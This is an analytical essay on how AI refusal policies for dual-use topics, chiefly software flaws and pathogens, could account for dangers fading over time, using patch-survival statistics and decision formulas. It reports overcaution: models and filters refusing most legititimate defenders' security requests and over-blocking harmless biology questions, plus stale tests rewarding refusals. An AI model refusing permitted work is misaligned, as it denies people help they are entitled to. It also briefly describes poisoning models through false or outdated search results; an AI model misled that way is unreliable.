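Both companies relax their safeguards for security professionals after checking who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organizations | Two days |
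| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests and writing exploits | Organizations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, with up to 25 users | None |

People without verification can still use Anthropic's generally available models for much security work. An October 2026 version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page lists patching known flaws and searching one's own code for new ones. According to the page, filters may interrupt malware analysis and attempts to confirm that an exploit works.

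The access levels depend on the type of work, not the age of the flaw. A tester needs the same level of access to write an exploit for a 12-year-old flaw as for one from last week. The program's expiry dates apply to credentials. For example, until December 15, 2026, an organization with Defense Access must replace its API keys, the passwords its software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. After that date, it can't use API keys at all.

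OpenAI launched its program, Daybreak, with three tiers in May 2026 (CyberScoop, *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*) and reorganized it in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a "Blue" tier, which gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the usual filters, and a "Red" tier, which adds a model trained for security work. Applicants must prove their identity and promise to do only authorized work. OpenAI later committed $1 billion in subsidized access and training, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

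With verification, a professional who has a good reason to study an old flaw can get help without anyone deciding whether the flaw is still dangerous. Verification does little for a student, a curious owner or a locksmith, who has no certificate to show and may have only one question.

The companies do consider time when they decide who gets a powerful model. Anthropic explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that restricting its Mythos models gave defenders "a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models became widely available. This reasoning supports a temporary restriction, much like the delay before a researcher publishes a flaw. But it concerns the general ability to find flaws, and Anthropic set no end date for the window.

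### How fast a refusal can change

A model's refusal may come from its training, a separate filter, instructions that accompany the conversation or limits on the user's account, so a company can't make the model answer a question just by deleting a line from its written rules. Some of these sources of refusal take much longer to change than others.

| Source of the restriction | What the company has to do | Time needed |
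|---|---|---|
| Training | Retrain the model | Up to about three months, by OpenAI's aim |
| Filter | Rewrite the filter's rules and retrain it | Two weeks to several weeks at Anthropic in 2026 |
| Instructions | Edit some text | Minutes, in principle |
| Account | Approve or withdraw access | Two days for Anthropic's Defense level |
| The whole model | Switch it off | Immediate at Anthropic in June 2026 |

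Training is the slowest to change. OpenAI writes the Model Spec to describe behavior up to about three months ahead of its current models, and it admits that training may lag behind the text. Training a model to refuse one kind of request may also make it refuse similar ones that its developer never meant to restrict. Loosening a rule can presumably have the opposite effect, making the model answer requests that the developer still wants it to refuse.

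Filters are quicker to update because they are smaller AI systems that a company can retrain without changing the main model. In June 2026, Anthropic needed a new cybersecurity filter for Fable 5, the version of its most capable model that it had released to the public with strong safeguards. The company trained the filter in about two weeks, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Instructions are the quickest to change, and a developer could use them to give a model today's date or a list of flaws that no longer matter. But OpenAI ranks instructions by authority and gives its rule on information hazards the highest rank, so neither outside companies that build on its models nor their users can relax it.

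When several layers can block an answer, the user sees only what the strictest one allows. If a company stopped filtering answers about an old flaw but didn't change the model's training, the model might still refuse to discuss it. Any end date for a refusal would have to apply to every layer.

### Refusals to defenders

OpenAI measured how much difference the layers make by giving its models requests for advanced security work, such as combining several flaws into an exploit or bypassing a login check, and counting how often they complied.

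| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without filters (Daybreak Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the completion rate by half a percentage point, while extra training raised it by another 93 points. Nearly all refusals of these requests therefore came from the model's training. An approved defender on the Blue tier who needed this kind of help would still hardly ever have received it.

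The test does not show that 98% of the refusals were mistakes. One of the requests was for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and reads the browser's login cookies. An authorized tester might need such a tool, but a thief would want it too, and refusing is reasonable when the model can't tell them apart. OpenAI also chose requests that were likely to be difficult for its models, so the rates do not apply to security questions in general. It published one rate for all the requests, without the number of requests or a separate figure for old flaws. OpenAI was also introducing a product whose selling point was that it refused less.

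Outside security researchers had also told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had built for them, kept refusing their requests. Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block work their access level allows.

Anthropic's biology filter is a better measure of over-refusal because the company has since decided that it was blocking too much. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the filter sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's own testing.

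If the test questions stayed the same, at least 85% of those the old filter caught were ones that Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 can safely answer. They included requests to explain symptoms or laboratory results, as well as ordinary questions from students. Anthropic had expected this. It made its "safety margin", the zone of probably harmless questions that it blocks anyway, very wide so that it could release the model without first spending weeks or months on a more precise filter. Users still got an answer from a less capable model, so each mistake did less harm than an outright refusal would have.

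Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Anthropic justifies this caution as a way to prevent uplift, which it describes as giving a malicious person abilities "they could not find anywhere else". That reasoning could support more leniency for well-known old material, but the restriction covers whole subjects. A researcher's question about the 1918 influenza virus would probably go to the weaker model too, regardless of how much immunity people now have.

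The cybersecurity filter that Anthropic trained in June stopped more of the requests it was meant to stop, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. All of these measurements come from the companies themselves, which choose the test questions and decide which refusals count as mistakes.

### Models that nobody can recall

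A company can change its filters or close an account only if the model runs on computers that the company or its partners control. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reported the shutdown and security experts' objections. The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned the next day.

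Nobody could have done this with an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own equipment and train it further. If the developer later withdraws the model, the copies people have already downloaded keep working.

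A mistake in an open-weight model's refusals is therefore hard to correct, whether the model refuses too little or too much. If the developer trained the model to explain a flaw that seemed harmless, and attackers then found a way to use it, old copies would go on explaining the flaw. If the developer trained the model to refuse, old copies would go on refusing long after the last affected device was scrapped. A determined person could probably remove the refusal with further training, which costs little compared with building a model, but an ordinary user would be stuck with it.

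Open models also limit what refusals by hosted models can achieve. Rescorla concludes that it isn't practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, since they can turn to an open model. He puts the best Chinese models, which include the best open ones, six months to a year behind the leading closed ones. If a hosted model refuses help that only the most capable models can give, an open model may be able to give it within about a year. A larger share of the people refused would then find that help elsewhere, so the refusal would prevent less harm.

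### Why a model may misjudge age

A rule that let models discuss old flaws would be useful only if the models could tell which flaws are old and no longer dangerous. A model learns from training data that stop at its knowledge cutoff. Rescorla notes that it can't answer questions about later events without outside help.

Suppose a model's training data end four weeks after CISA lists a flaw as exploited, and someone asks about the flaw 11 months later. In Qualys's latest survival curve, 35% of affected machines were still vulnerable at four weeks and 9% after a year. A model that treated the four-week figure as current would overestimate how many machines were still vulnerable almost fourfold, and might refuse for that reason.

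The opposite mistake, underestimating a risk, is more dangerous. Training data that ended in 2025 could at most have described the bugs behind PHP2Shell as ones that nobody could exploit. Data that ended in early November 2026 would have shown that October's patches had closed the route, but a related flaw reopened it three weeks later. Models trained on either set would have been correct when their data ended, but would have underestimated the danger by the end of November 2026.

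*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) lists outdated training data among the reasons that models make false statements, and a summary figure in the paper puts "staleness" at more than 50% after six months. That can't be true of everything a model learns, because physics and history change very little in six months. It is more plausible for fast-changing subjects, such as the patch status of software.

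A model may also be wrong about how much time has passed. A trained model has no internal clock, so it has to get the date from its instructions, a search or the user. The Verge recalled that Microsoft's Bing chatbot became known for getting the year wrong. A model that takes the last months of its training data as the present would treat a flaw from those months as new, even three years later.

A model can't rely on the user for the missing facts, because an attacker can claim that a product no longer exists or that every customer has installed the patch. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation.

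### What live search can fix

Many AI products can now search the web before they answer, which solves part of this problem. A search can supply today's date and may turn up the maker's announcement of a patch, a recall or the end of support. It can also reveal that a patch failed. With search, a model trained before October 2026 could have found reports of PHP2Shell within hours of the first announcement.

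The number of exposed targets is much harder to find. A maker's announcement shows that a patch exists but not how many people have installed it. Verizon published Qualys's counts months after the period they covered, and for a little-known product there may be no count at all. A model that checked only for a patch could treat the danger as over in the week when it was highest.

Search results can also be wrong, sometimes deliberately. OpenAI tells its models to treat web pages as information, not instructions, so a command on a page shouldn't be enough to make a model reveal something. But a false page could still lead a model to conclude that a product had been off the market for years. A cautious developer would therefore want the model to check an official source, such as CISA's catalog or the manufacturer's site, before treating a flaw as harmless.

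Search doesn't help if a separate filter blocks the whole subject, because the filter would stop the answer even if the model had correctly established that the last affected device was gone.

### Tests that go out of date

Developers check refusals by giving a model a set of test requests and comparing its answers with the ones they want. The desired answers can change while the requests stay the same. OpenAI released a set of such tests, built from a small number of representative examples, with its March 2026 account of the Model Spec. It noted that newer models scored better partly because it had judged the older ones by more recent rules, although it thought this effect was small.

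Even a harmless example can go out of date. The approved answer in the Model Spec would become wrong if the US government stopped regulating Ebola as a select agent.

An outdated refusal test can reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a test has 200 requests that were all dangerous originally, but 40 of them concern products that no longer exist. A model that refuses all 200 scores 100%, while one that answers those 40 and refuses the rest scores 80%, even though it is more useful and no more dangerous. A developer who trained its models to score well on this test would be training them to refuse harmless questions.

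Deleting every old request would be just as bad, because a question about making smallpox virus belongs in the test however long ago it was written. Someone with the right expertise has to judge each request again and look for dangers that the test leaves out. Nobody writing a test in 2024 would have had a reason to include the PHP bugs, so in October 2026 a model could have explained in detail how to exploit them without losing a point.

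## How could a hazard half-life be estimated?

A developer rechecking its old refusal rules needs to estimate how much danger is left. The public data on software flaws are good enough to calculate this, although a single half-life describes the decline well only for about the first month. There are almost no such data for pathogens, so any estimate is mostly expert opinion.

### A method in six steps

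1. Define the harm and the starting date. "Damage from software flaws" is too vague. "Yearly losses to American hospitals from attacks on this flaw, starting on the day of the patch" is something people can try to count.
2. Choose a measure for each factor of the model. For a software flaw, unpatched machines can stand for *N* and attacks on decoy servers for *a*. The gap in success between attackers with and without the information gives *u*, and insurance payouts give *L*.
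3. Build a survival curve for the exposed targets.
4. Fit a formula to the curve and combine it with the trends in the other factors.
5. Test the result on data that played no part in the fit, such as later dates or another year.
6. State the uncertainty as a range, and list the events that would make the estimate obsolete.

### Targets still exposed when the data end

Survival curves are easy to get wrong because some targets are still exposed when observation stops. Statisticians call these cases censored. For example, if an owner stops scanning an unpatched machine on day 10, we know only that any patch came later.

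The usual way to deal with censoring is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, named after two statisticians. On each day when someone installs a patch, it takes the share of machines under observation that remain unpatched, and it multiplies these shares together:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here *n* is the number of unpatched machines under observation just before that day's patching, and *d* is the number patched that day. A censored machine counts in *n* until observation of it ends.

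Suppose ten machines have a flaw. Owners patch two on day 5, three on day 20 and one on day 40. Owners stop scanning two others on day 10 and another on day 25. The last machine is still unpatched when the study ends on day 60.

| Day | Unpatched and under observation | Patched that day | Estimated share still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 80% |
| 20 | 6 | 3 | 80% × 3/6 = 40% |
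| 40 | 2 | 1 | 40% × 1/2 = 20% |

Simpler methods give misleading answers. If we leave out the four machines that nobody saw patched, one of the remaining six (17%) is still exposed after day 20 and none after day 40. If we count all four as exposed until the end, the figures are 50% and 40%. Kaplan-Meier falls in between, at 40% and 20%, because it uses only what is known about each machine.

Some published analyses leave out cases that are still open. Tenable's *what is the lifespan of a vulnerability* found that 54% of flaws were still unfixed after 120 days, but it excluded flaws that nobody ever fixed because they "can skew the overall results". Excluding them makes the share of unfixed flaws appear to fall faster than it does.

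Kaplan-Meier assumes that the machines that drop out would have been patched at the same speed as the ones that stay. But a company that cancels its scanning service may well be neglecting its patches too, which would make the estimate too optimistic.

### Fitting the software data

The best data to practice on are Qualys's records of known-exploited flaws for the year to October 2025, which cover 527 million instances, each of them one flaw on one machine. Owners had left 35% of the instances open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. The simplest fit is an exponential that starts at 100% and passes through that point:

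S(t) = exp(−kt), with k = ln(1/0.35)/28 ≈ 0.0375 a day

The half-life is ln(2)/k, or about 18.5 days. The formula predicts that about one instance in 850,000, or roughly 600 in all, would still be open after 364 days, but Qualys reports about 47 million. The formula matches the data at four weeks, but its one-year estimate is too low by a factor of more than 70,000.

An obvious repair is to assume that owners never fix 9% of the instances and fix the other 91% at a steady rate:

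S(t) = 0.09 + 0.91 × exp(−kt)

Passing this curve through day 28 gives k ≈ 0.045 a day, and a half-life of 15.5 days for the part that closes. It matches day 364 too, but only because the 9% came from there. The dates that played no part in the fit are a fairer test:

| Days after listing | Reported open | Plain exponential | With a 9% remainder | With a 9% remainder, starting at 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
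| 0 | 86% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| 7 | 68% | 77% | 76% | 68% |
| 28 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 91 | 21% | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| 182 | 13% | 0.1% | 9% | 9% |
| 364 | 9% | 0.0001% | 9% | 9% |

The curve with a 9% remainder is eight percentage points too high at day 7 and ten too low at day 91. It is too high at day 7 because owners had already fixed about 14% of the instances by the end of the day CISA listed the flaw, so the curve should start at 86%. Starting it there, as in the last column, raises the half-life of the part that closes to about 18 days and removes the error at day 7.

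The correction barely changes the estimate for day 91, which is still about 49 million open instances too low. A likely reason is that some owners and some kinds of machine are much slower to patch than others. Suppose half of a group of machines have a patching half-life of 7 days and the other half have one of 56 days. On day 28, 38% of them are still exposed, almost all from the slow half. A single exponential curve fitted to that point puts 79% exposed at day 7, when the true figure is 71%, and 6% at day 84, when the true figure is 18%. Any mixture of patching speeds makes the curve too high before the fitted point and too low after it, because the fast machines are patched early and mostly slow ones remain.

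Adding a slow group would improve the fit but not make it exact. In a mixture, the patching rate falls gradually, while Qualys's figures show owners closing about 3% of the open instances a day for the first four weeks and then less than 1% a day over the next nine weeks. Monthly patching schedules might explain the sudden change, since a machine that misses one round has to wait for the next.

Reporting several half-lives may be more honest than looking for a better formula. By interpolation between Qualys's figures, exposure halved in about 22 days from the listing, again in another nine weeks, and a third time in a little over five months.

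### How long did Qualys watch the last 9%?

A remainder measured "after a year" should include only machines observed for a full year, but many of the machines in Qualys's remainder probably were not. Qualys notes that day 364 is a fixed point on the curve and doesn't represent a full year of observation for every flaw, because CISA listed some flaws late in the reporting year.

Qualys may have counted every instance still open when observation ended as open at day 364, even where CISA had listed the flaw only weeks earlier. That would explain why its two counts are nearly equal, with 47.3 million instances open at day 364 and 47.1 million at the end of observation. If so, 9% is too high, because owners would have fixed some of those instances before the year was up. Qualys takes the flat end of the curve as a sign that owners have given up, but it could also be partly due to how few flaws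 Qualys had watched for that long. Qualys warns of the opposite bias, and a Kaplan-Meier estimate from the original records would show whether 9% is too high.

The previous year's instances had a longer observation period, and the share still open kept shrinking. Of the 15.1 million open at day 364, owners had fixed 4.4 million by the end of observation, which lowered the open share from 5.1% to 3.6%.

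Uncertainty about the remainder hardly affects the half-life. If the true remainder is 5% instead of 9%, the half-life in the uncorrected fit rises only from 15.5 days to about 17, but the number of machines left for attackers falls from 47 million to 26 million. An estimate should therefore state the remainder separately, with its own range.

### Testing on another year

The strictest test of a fitted curve is to predict the following year. The curve for the year to October 2024 would have predicted that, of the next year's 527 million instances, 27% (142 million) would be open at day 28 and 5.1% (27 million) at day 364. The actual numbers were 184 million and 47 million.

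With so many records, the random error in the 35% figure is only about 0.002 percentage points, but over four years the share open at day 28 ranged from 27% to 45%. That corresponds to half-lives of 15 to 24 days for the plain exponential. The highest share comes from the year in which CISA launched its catalog, so it may be unusual, but the spread between years is still a far better guide to next year's uncertainty than the random error.

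The choice of starting date also affects how stable the estimate is. Counting from the CISA listing, the share still open at day 7 varied by 11 percentage points over the four years. Counting from the day an owner's scanner first detected the flaw, the share stayed between 58% and 64%. Abbasi reports that Verizon suggests this may be a kind of "speed of light" for patching that depends on human approval. Four years are too few to establish a law, but the date of first detection is the better starting point because it gives a steadier estimate.

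### From exposed machines to danger

A survival curve for patches describes only *N*. An unpatched machine is harmed only if someone attacks it, and attackers use some flaws far more widely than others. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all known-exploited flaws were never seen in attacks on more than 1 in 5,000 organizations, and fewer than 5% were seen in attacks on more than 1 in 10.

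To see how this changes a half-life, suppose that attempts per exposed machine rise to five times their initial level by day 28, as an exploit circulates, then fall to three times by day 91 and to half by day 364. Multiplying these invented numbers by Qualys's exposure figures gives the relative danger:

| Day | Share exposed | Attempts per exposed machine | Relative danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 1 | 0.86 |
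| 28 | 35% | 5 | 1.75 |
| 91 | 21% | 3 | 0.62 |
| 364 | 9% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Exposure halves in about three weeks, but after four weeks the danger has doubled. The danger falls below half its starting level only after about four months. When danger rises before it falls, the most useful definition of the half-life is the time until the danger drops below half its starting level and stays there.

Real figures for *a* are harder to get than patch counts. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 they recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws it added to its own catalog. CISA's catalog included only 12 of those 61. No single sensor network detects most attacks, so an analyst who relies on one will miss many flaws that attackers are using.

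### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

The most widely used public estimate of attacker interest is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes a daily score for each publicly listed flaw. The score is the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) proposed an earlier model that used a longer period, predicting whether attackers would exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure. According to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the group behind EPSS found the one-year period impractical, because most defenders are deciding what to patch in the next round. The early model was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. Later ones use machine learning on hundreds of variables, including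 the flaw's age, the software's vendor, online discussion and any published exploit code.

The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out on June 15, 2026, and scores more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* an accuracy of 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. On this measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, random guessing would get about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would get 1.

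In *Ties at the Top*, an outside test of version 4, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 that CISA had not listed within 30 days. They ranked the flaws by their EPSS scores on day 30 and checked which ones CISA listed over the following 180 days. CISA listed 40, and 16 of those were in the top 5% by EPSS score. A random 5% would have contained two, and a selection by severity score contained five.

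The result was less impressive for flaws from the first quarter of 2026. EPSS caught 3 of 11 and the severity score caught 4, although breaking ties between equal severity scores differently could have reversed that order. Eleven cases are too few to support a strong conclusion. CISA's catalog is also an incomplete record of attacks, so some of the apparent misses and false alarms may not be errors.

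In the 2025 results, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the flaws ranked outside the top 5% later appeared on CISA's list. But there were so many of these flaws that they made up 24 of the 40 listings. A rule that treated every low-scoring flaw as harmless would therefore usually be right but would still miss most of the flaws that CISA listed.

Scores can also change quickly. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw published on December 19, 2025, whose score rose from 3.5% after a week to 63.8% after 30 days. CISA listed it in March 2026.

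EPSS alone can't supply a half-life. A flaw that attackers try once can have the same score as one they try a million times, so the score measures *a* only roughly. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that EPSS ignores the damage an attack would do and any defenses an organization has. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that FIRST also keeps the data and the model private, so outsiders can test the scores but can't check how they are produced.

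The daily score also leaves out recent attacks, partly because the companies that supply attack data also sell it. FIRST therefore tells users to trust evidence that a flaw is under attack over the score. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, refers to the system's "known inaccurate values" and proposes a supplementary measure that combines a flaw's past scores to estimate whether attackers have already used it. For example, if a flaw scored 5% in each of 12 months and the months were independent, the chance of at least one attempt would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. But this measure has an unknown margin of error too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Introduces New Metric to Measure Likelihood of Vulnerability Exploits*.

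### How good are the data in other fields?

| Field | Quality of data | What people can count | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Good | Unpatched machines, observed attacks | Machines nobody scans, attacks nobody sees |
| Vehicles | Fair | Theft claims, upgrades, scrapped cars | Uninsured cars, how many thieves know the method |
| Chemicals | Poor | Prices, purity, hospital admissions, labs found | Private stocks, failed attempts |
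| Pathogens | Almost none | Immunity to some diseases, the cost of DNA synthesis | Attempts, and how much information helps |

The counts for vehicles are decent, but the estimated half-life depends heavily on which count an analyst chooses. Theft claims for Hyundais and Kias without immobilizers had a half-life of about 10 months, compared with 15 years for cars on the road. An analyst should report both figures.

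Chemical data come mainly from illegal drugs, where there are enough users and arrests to show a trend. Drug prices and purity are only indirect signs of how hard a recipe is to use. No comparable data exist for homemade explosives.

The record of attacks with engineered pathogens is too sparse for statistics to rule out much. If a type of attack has never happened in *n* years of watching, the highest yearly rate compatible with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 3/*n*. Twenty years without an attack are therefore compatible with any rate from near zero up to 0.15 a year (about one attack every seven years). Because such a record also can't show whether the rate is rising or falling, a half-life calculated from it would be meaningless.

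### Asking experts

Where there is nothing to count, the main alternative is structured expert judgment. Organizers question experts separately on narrow points, such as how much the cost of a technique will fall in five years, and ask for ranges instead of single numbers. In a well-known version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts also answer test questions whose answers only the organizers know. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such questions, about nine should contain the right answer. An expert only four of whose ranges contain the right answer gets little weight in the final estimate, as does one whose ranges are too wide to be informative.

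Experts' estimated ranges tend to be too narrow. Weighting experts by their scores on test questions usually works better than taking a simple average of their estimates, but the weights are useful only to the extent that the questions test relevant knowledge. An expert who can accurately estimate last year's vaccination rates may have no special insight into what a malicious novice could do with an old paper.

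Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected AI to more than double the share of novices who finished the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial, but the trial found no such effect. Although the trial was small, the forecast for novices with AI was above even its wide margin of error. The forecasters overestimated the risk in this case, but they might not always err on the side of caution.

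Splitting the question into the four factors makes disagreements easier to locate but does not remove the uncertainty. Suppose the experts' estimate of each factor could be wrong threefold in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine (3 raised to the power √4). If the same mistaken belief affects all four estimates, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81. With ranges that wide, a panel may agree that a danger is growing but be unable to say how fast.

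### When AI changes what attacks cost

Every estimate based on past data assumes that attackers will keep behaving as they did. Many flaws are safe only because exploiting them costs more than it brings in, and AI can lower that cost even if the flawed code stays the same.

Suppose a flaw affects 20,000 machines, an exploit costs $20,000 to develop, and each vulnerable machine is worth an average of $5 to a criminal. Developing the exploit is profitable only while at least 4,000 machines, or 20%, are vulnerable. On Qualys's curve, the share falls to that level after about three months. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the threshold drops to 100 machines, and 1,800 are still vulnerable after a year. Owners patch at the same speed in both cases, but developing the exploit stays profitable for more than a year instead of three months.

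The patching data predate the latest jump in AI's abilities. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered them before Anthropic released Claude Mythos. Even so, Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes AI as speeding up attacks "from months to hours".

VulnCheck's counts show less change so far. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, close to its figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Using the same 31-day window each time mostly avoids the problem of censoring, but it misses attacks that begin later. If exploits become easier to write, attackers might turn to old flaws they had ignored, and those attacks would take years to appear in the data.

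Prediction models have the same difficulty, because they learn from past attacks. FIRST once expected to update EPSS at least twice a year, but two years passed between versions 3 and 4, and 15 months between versions 4 and 5. AI may also help defenders patch faster, which would make old survival curves too pessimistic.

Small changes in attackers' behavior can greatly change the estimated half-life. In the second half of Qualys's year, the exposed share fell at a pace that would halve it about every 10 months. If attempts per exposed machine stay constant, the danger has the same half-life. If attempts double every year, their growth offsets much of the decline in exposure, and the half-life grows to between six and seven years. If attempts double every 10 months, the danger does not fall.

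## Should refusal policies contain explicit half-lives?

A half-life would be most useful in a refusal policy for deciding when to review a restriction. It suits software flaws and consumer products because someone can count the remaining targets. It is too unreliable a basis for unlocking answers automatically, since some dangers never fall far enough, others come back, and a growing danger has no half-life.

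### When to answer

For each kind of question, a developer has to compare two quantities. H is the expected harm per year that answering would add, and B is the yearly benefit to everyone who asks for a good reason. The developer should answer once H falls below B. If H starts at H₀ and halves every T months, that happens after

t* = T × log₂(H₀/B)

Suppose answering would at first do 40 times as much harm as good, and the harm halves every 10 months, roughly as theft claims for vulnerable Hyundais and Kias did. The harm would then take 10 × log₂(40), or about 53 months, to fall to the level of the good, and the refusal would last until then.

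The wait depends most on the half-life. If T is really 20 months, the wait doubles to 106 months. If H₀ is really twice as high, the wait grows by only one half-life, to 63 months.

A permanent remainder can keep the restriction from ever lapsing. If 9% of the original harm never fades, H never falls below 3.6B. More generally, if a share r of the harm is permanent, the wait is

t* = T × log₂((1 − r)/(B/H₀ − r))

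A remainder of 1% lengthens the wait from 53 months to 60, and a remainder of 2% lengthens it to 76. If the remainder is 2.5% or more, H never falls below B. A policy that states a half-life should therefore also state the remainder.

Public availability shortens the wait, because H includes only the harm that the model's answers add. If nine in ten people the model refuses would find the same information elsewhere, H₀ drops from 40B to 4B and the wait drops from 53 months to 20. Even with a 9% remainder, the restriction would then end after 25 months.

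The benefit can also fade, as fewer honest people ask about a disappearing product. If B halves every 20 months and H every 10, the wait doubles to 106 months.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose a similar comparison for computer security. Experts rate a request on five factors: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how harmful the attack could be, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for it. The developer then turns the ratings into a rule. One very restrictive version allows only requests with low risk and at least a moderate benefit to defenders. The factors don't include the age of a flaw or whether a patch exists, although the harm rating could fall if fewer targets were exposed.

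Linder and colleagues assess the harm from a single answer but the benefit across all users, reasoning that a few skilled attackers cause most of the harm. In the formula, however, H and B must cover the same answers. Comparing the harm from one answer with the benefit of a thousand would make almost any restriction look unnecessary.

### Fixed categories and expiry dates

OpenAI and Anthropic now rely mostly on fixed categories, which need only a definition of what the model should refuse and enough examples to train it. Nobody has to track which flaws have been patched or which cars have been scrapped, and users can't get an exception by arguing that a danger has passed. Fixed categories work well for nuclear weapon designs, whose danger is roughly constant.

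The drawback is that a fixed category can outlast the reason for it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aircraft certification, calls this default "implicit permanent validity". It argues that governance documents should state the conditions under which they still apply. A developer that sets no such conditions for a category is in effect claiming that H will always exceed B, even if it has never compared them.

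An expiry date requires an estimate of T but no monitoring afterward. The United States uses expiry dates for some export controls on new technologies. According to the Federal Register (2020), the government's official journal, a temporary control in the "0Y521" series lasts one year unless officials extend it, which requires the government to propose the control to the relevant international body.

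One such control covers software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) records that the control began in January 2020 and that officials extended it in 2021 and again in 2022, for a total of three years. The annual limit forced officials to decide publicly each year whether to extend the control, though it didn't end the control quickly.

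The expiry date may also be wrong. If a developer sets a restriction to expire after 53 months, assuming a half-life of 10 months, and the half-life turns out to be 20, answering will still do more than six times as much harm as good when the restriction ends.

### Expiry events

An expiry event, such as a certain share of devices being patched, tracks the danger more closely than a date, provided the developer picks the right threshold and has the data to measure it. If H₀ is 40B and harm is proportional to the number of unpatched devices, H falls to B when 97.5% of devices are patched, so that is the right threshold. A developer who chose 90% would start answering while H was still 4B. In Qualys's latest data, owners had fixed only 91% of instances a year after CISA listed the flaw.

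An event can also end a restriction by raising the benefit of sharing the information. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting access to the most dangerous new pathogen data, to keep it from training AI models that could help design worse pathogens. It would lift the limits for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because sharing data quickly would then greatly benefit public health.

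The difficulty is recognizing the event in time. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked early in that outbreak. Researchers need the data most urgently in the first weeks of an epidemic, when officials may not yet know that it is significant.

Aviation has a more careful model. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools that companies use to develop aircraft systems. The standard defines which changes to a tool require a new approval, and it requires the applicant to prove whether a given change is one of them. A refusal policy could likewise list the events that reopen a decision, such as a failed patch or a new exploit, and specify who must produce the evidence.

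### A live check

A model could check a product's status each time someone asks about it. This requires a search tool, a list of trustworthy sources and a rule for what to do when the search finds nothing. This design is the only one of the five that could respond to a failed patch or a new wave of attacks on the day the news came out.

But a search can also return outdated documents that override a model's correct answer, a problem that *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines. In the PHP case, a model that knew about November's new flaw might find an October page announcing the patch and conclude that the danger had passed. Requiring the model to compare the dates of several official sources would reduce this risk.

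### Scheduled review

With scheduled review, experts reconsider each restriction at regular intervals. US law requires this for select agents. Every two years, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) must review its list of agents that threaten animals and plants. Its criteria resemble the decision rule. Officials consider how much harm an agent could do and whether treatments or vaccines exist. Since a 2018 law, they also consider whether listing an agent would hold back research more than the risk justifies.

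APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) announced the removal of five agents, effective January 2025. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and cause an illness in people that antibiotics can treat. Supporters of the change had told the agency that the rules were hindering vaccine research. A restriction can therefore prolong a danger by slowing the research that would reduce it.

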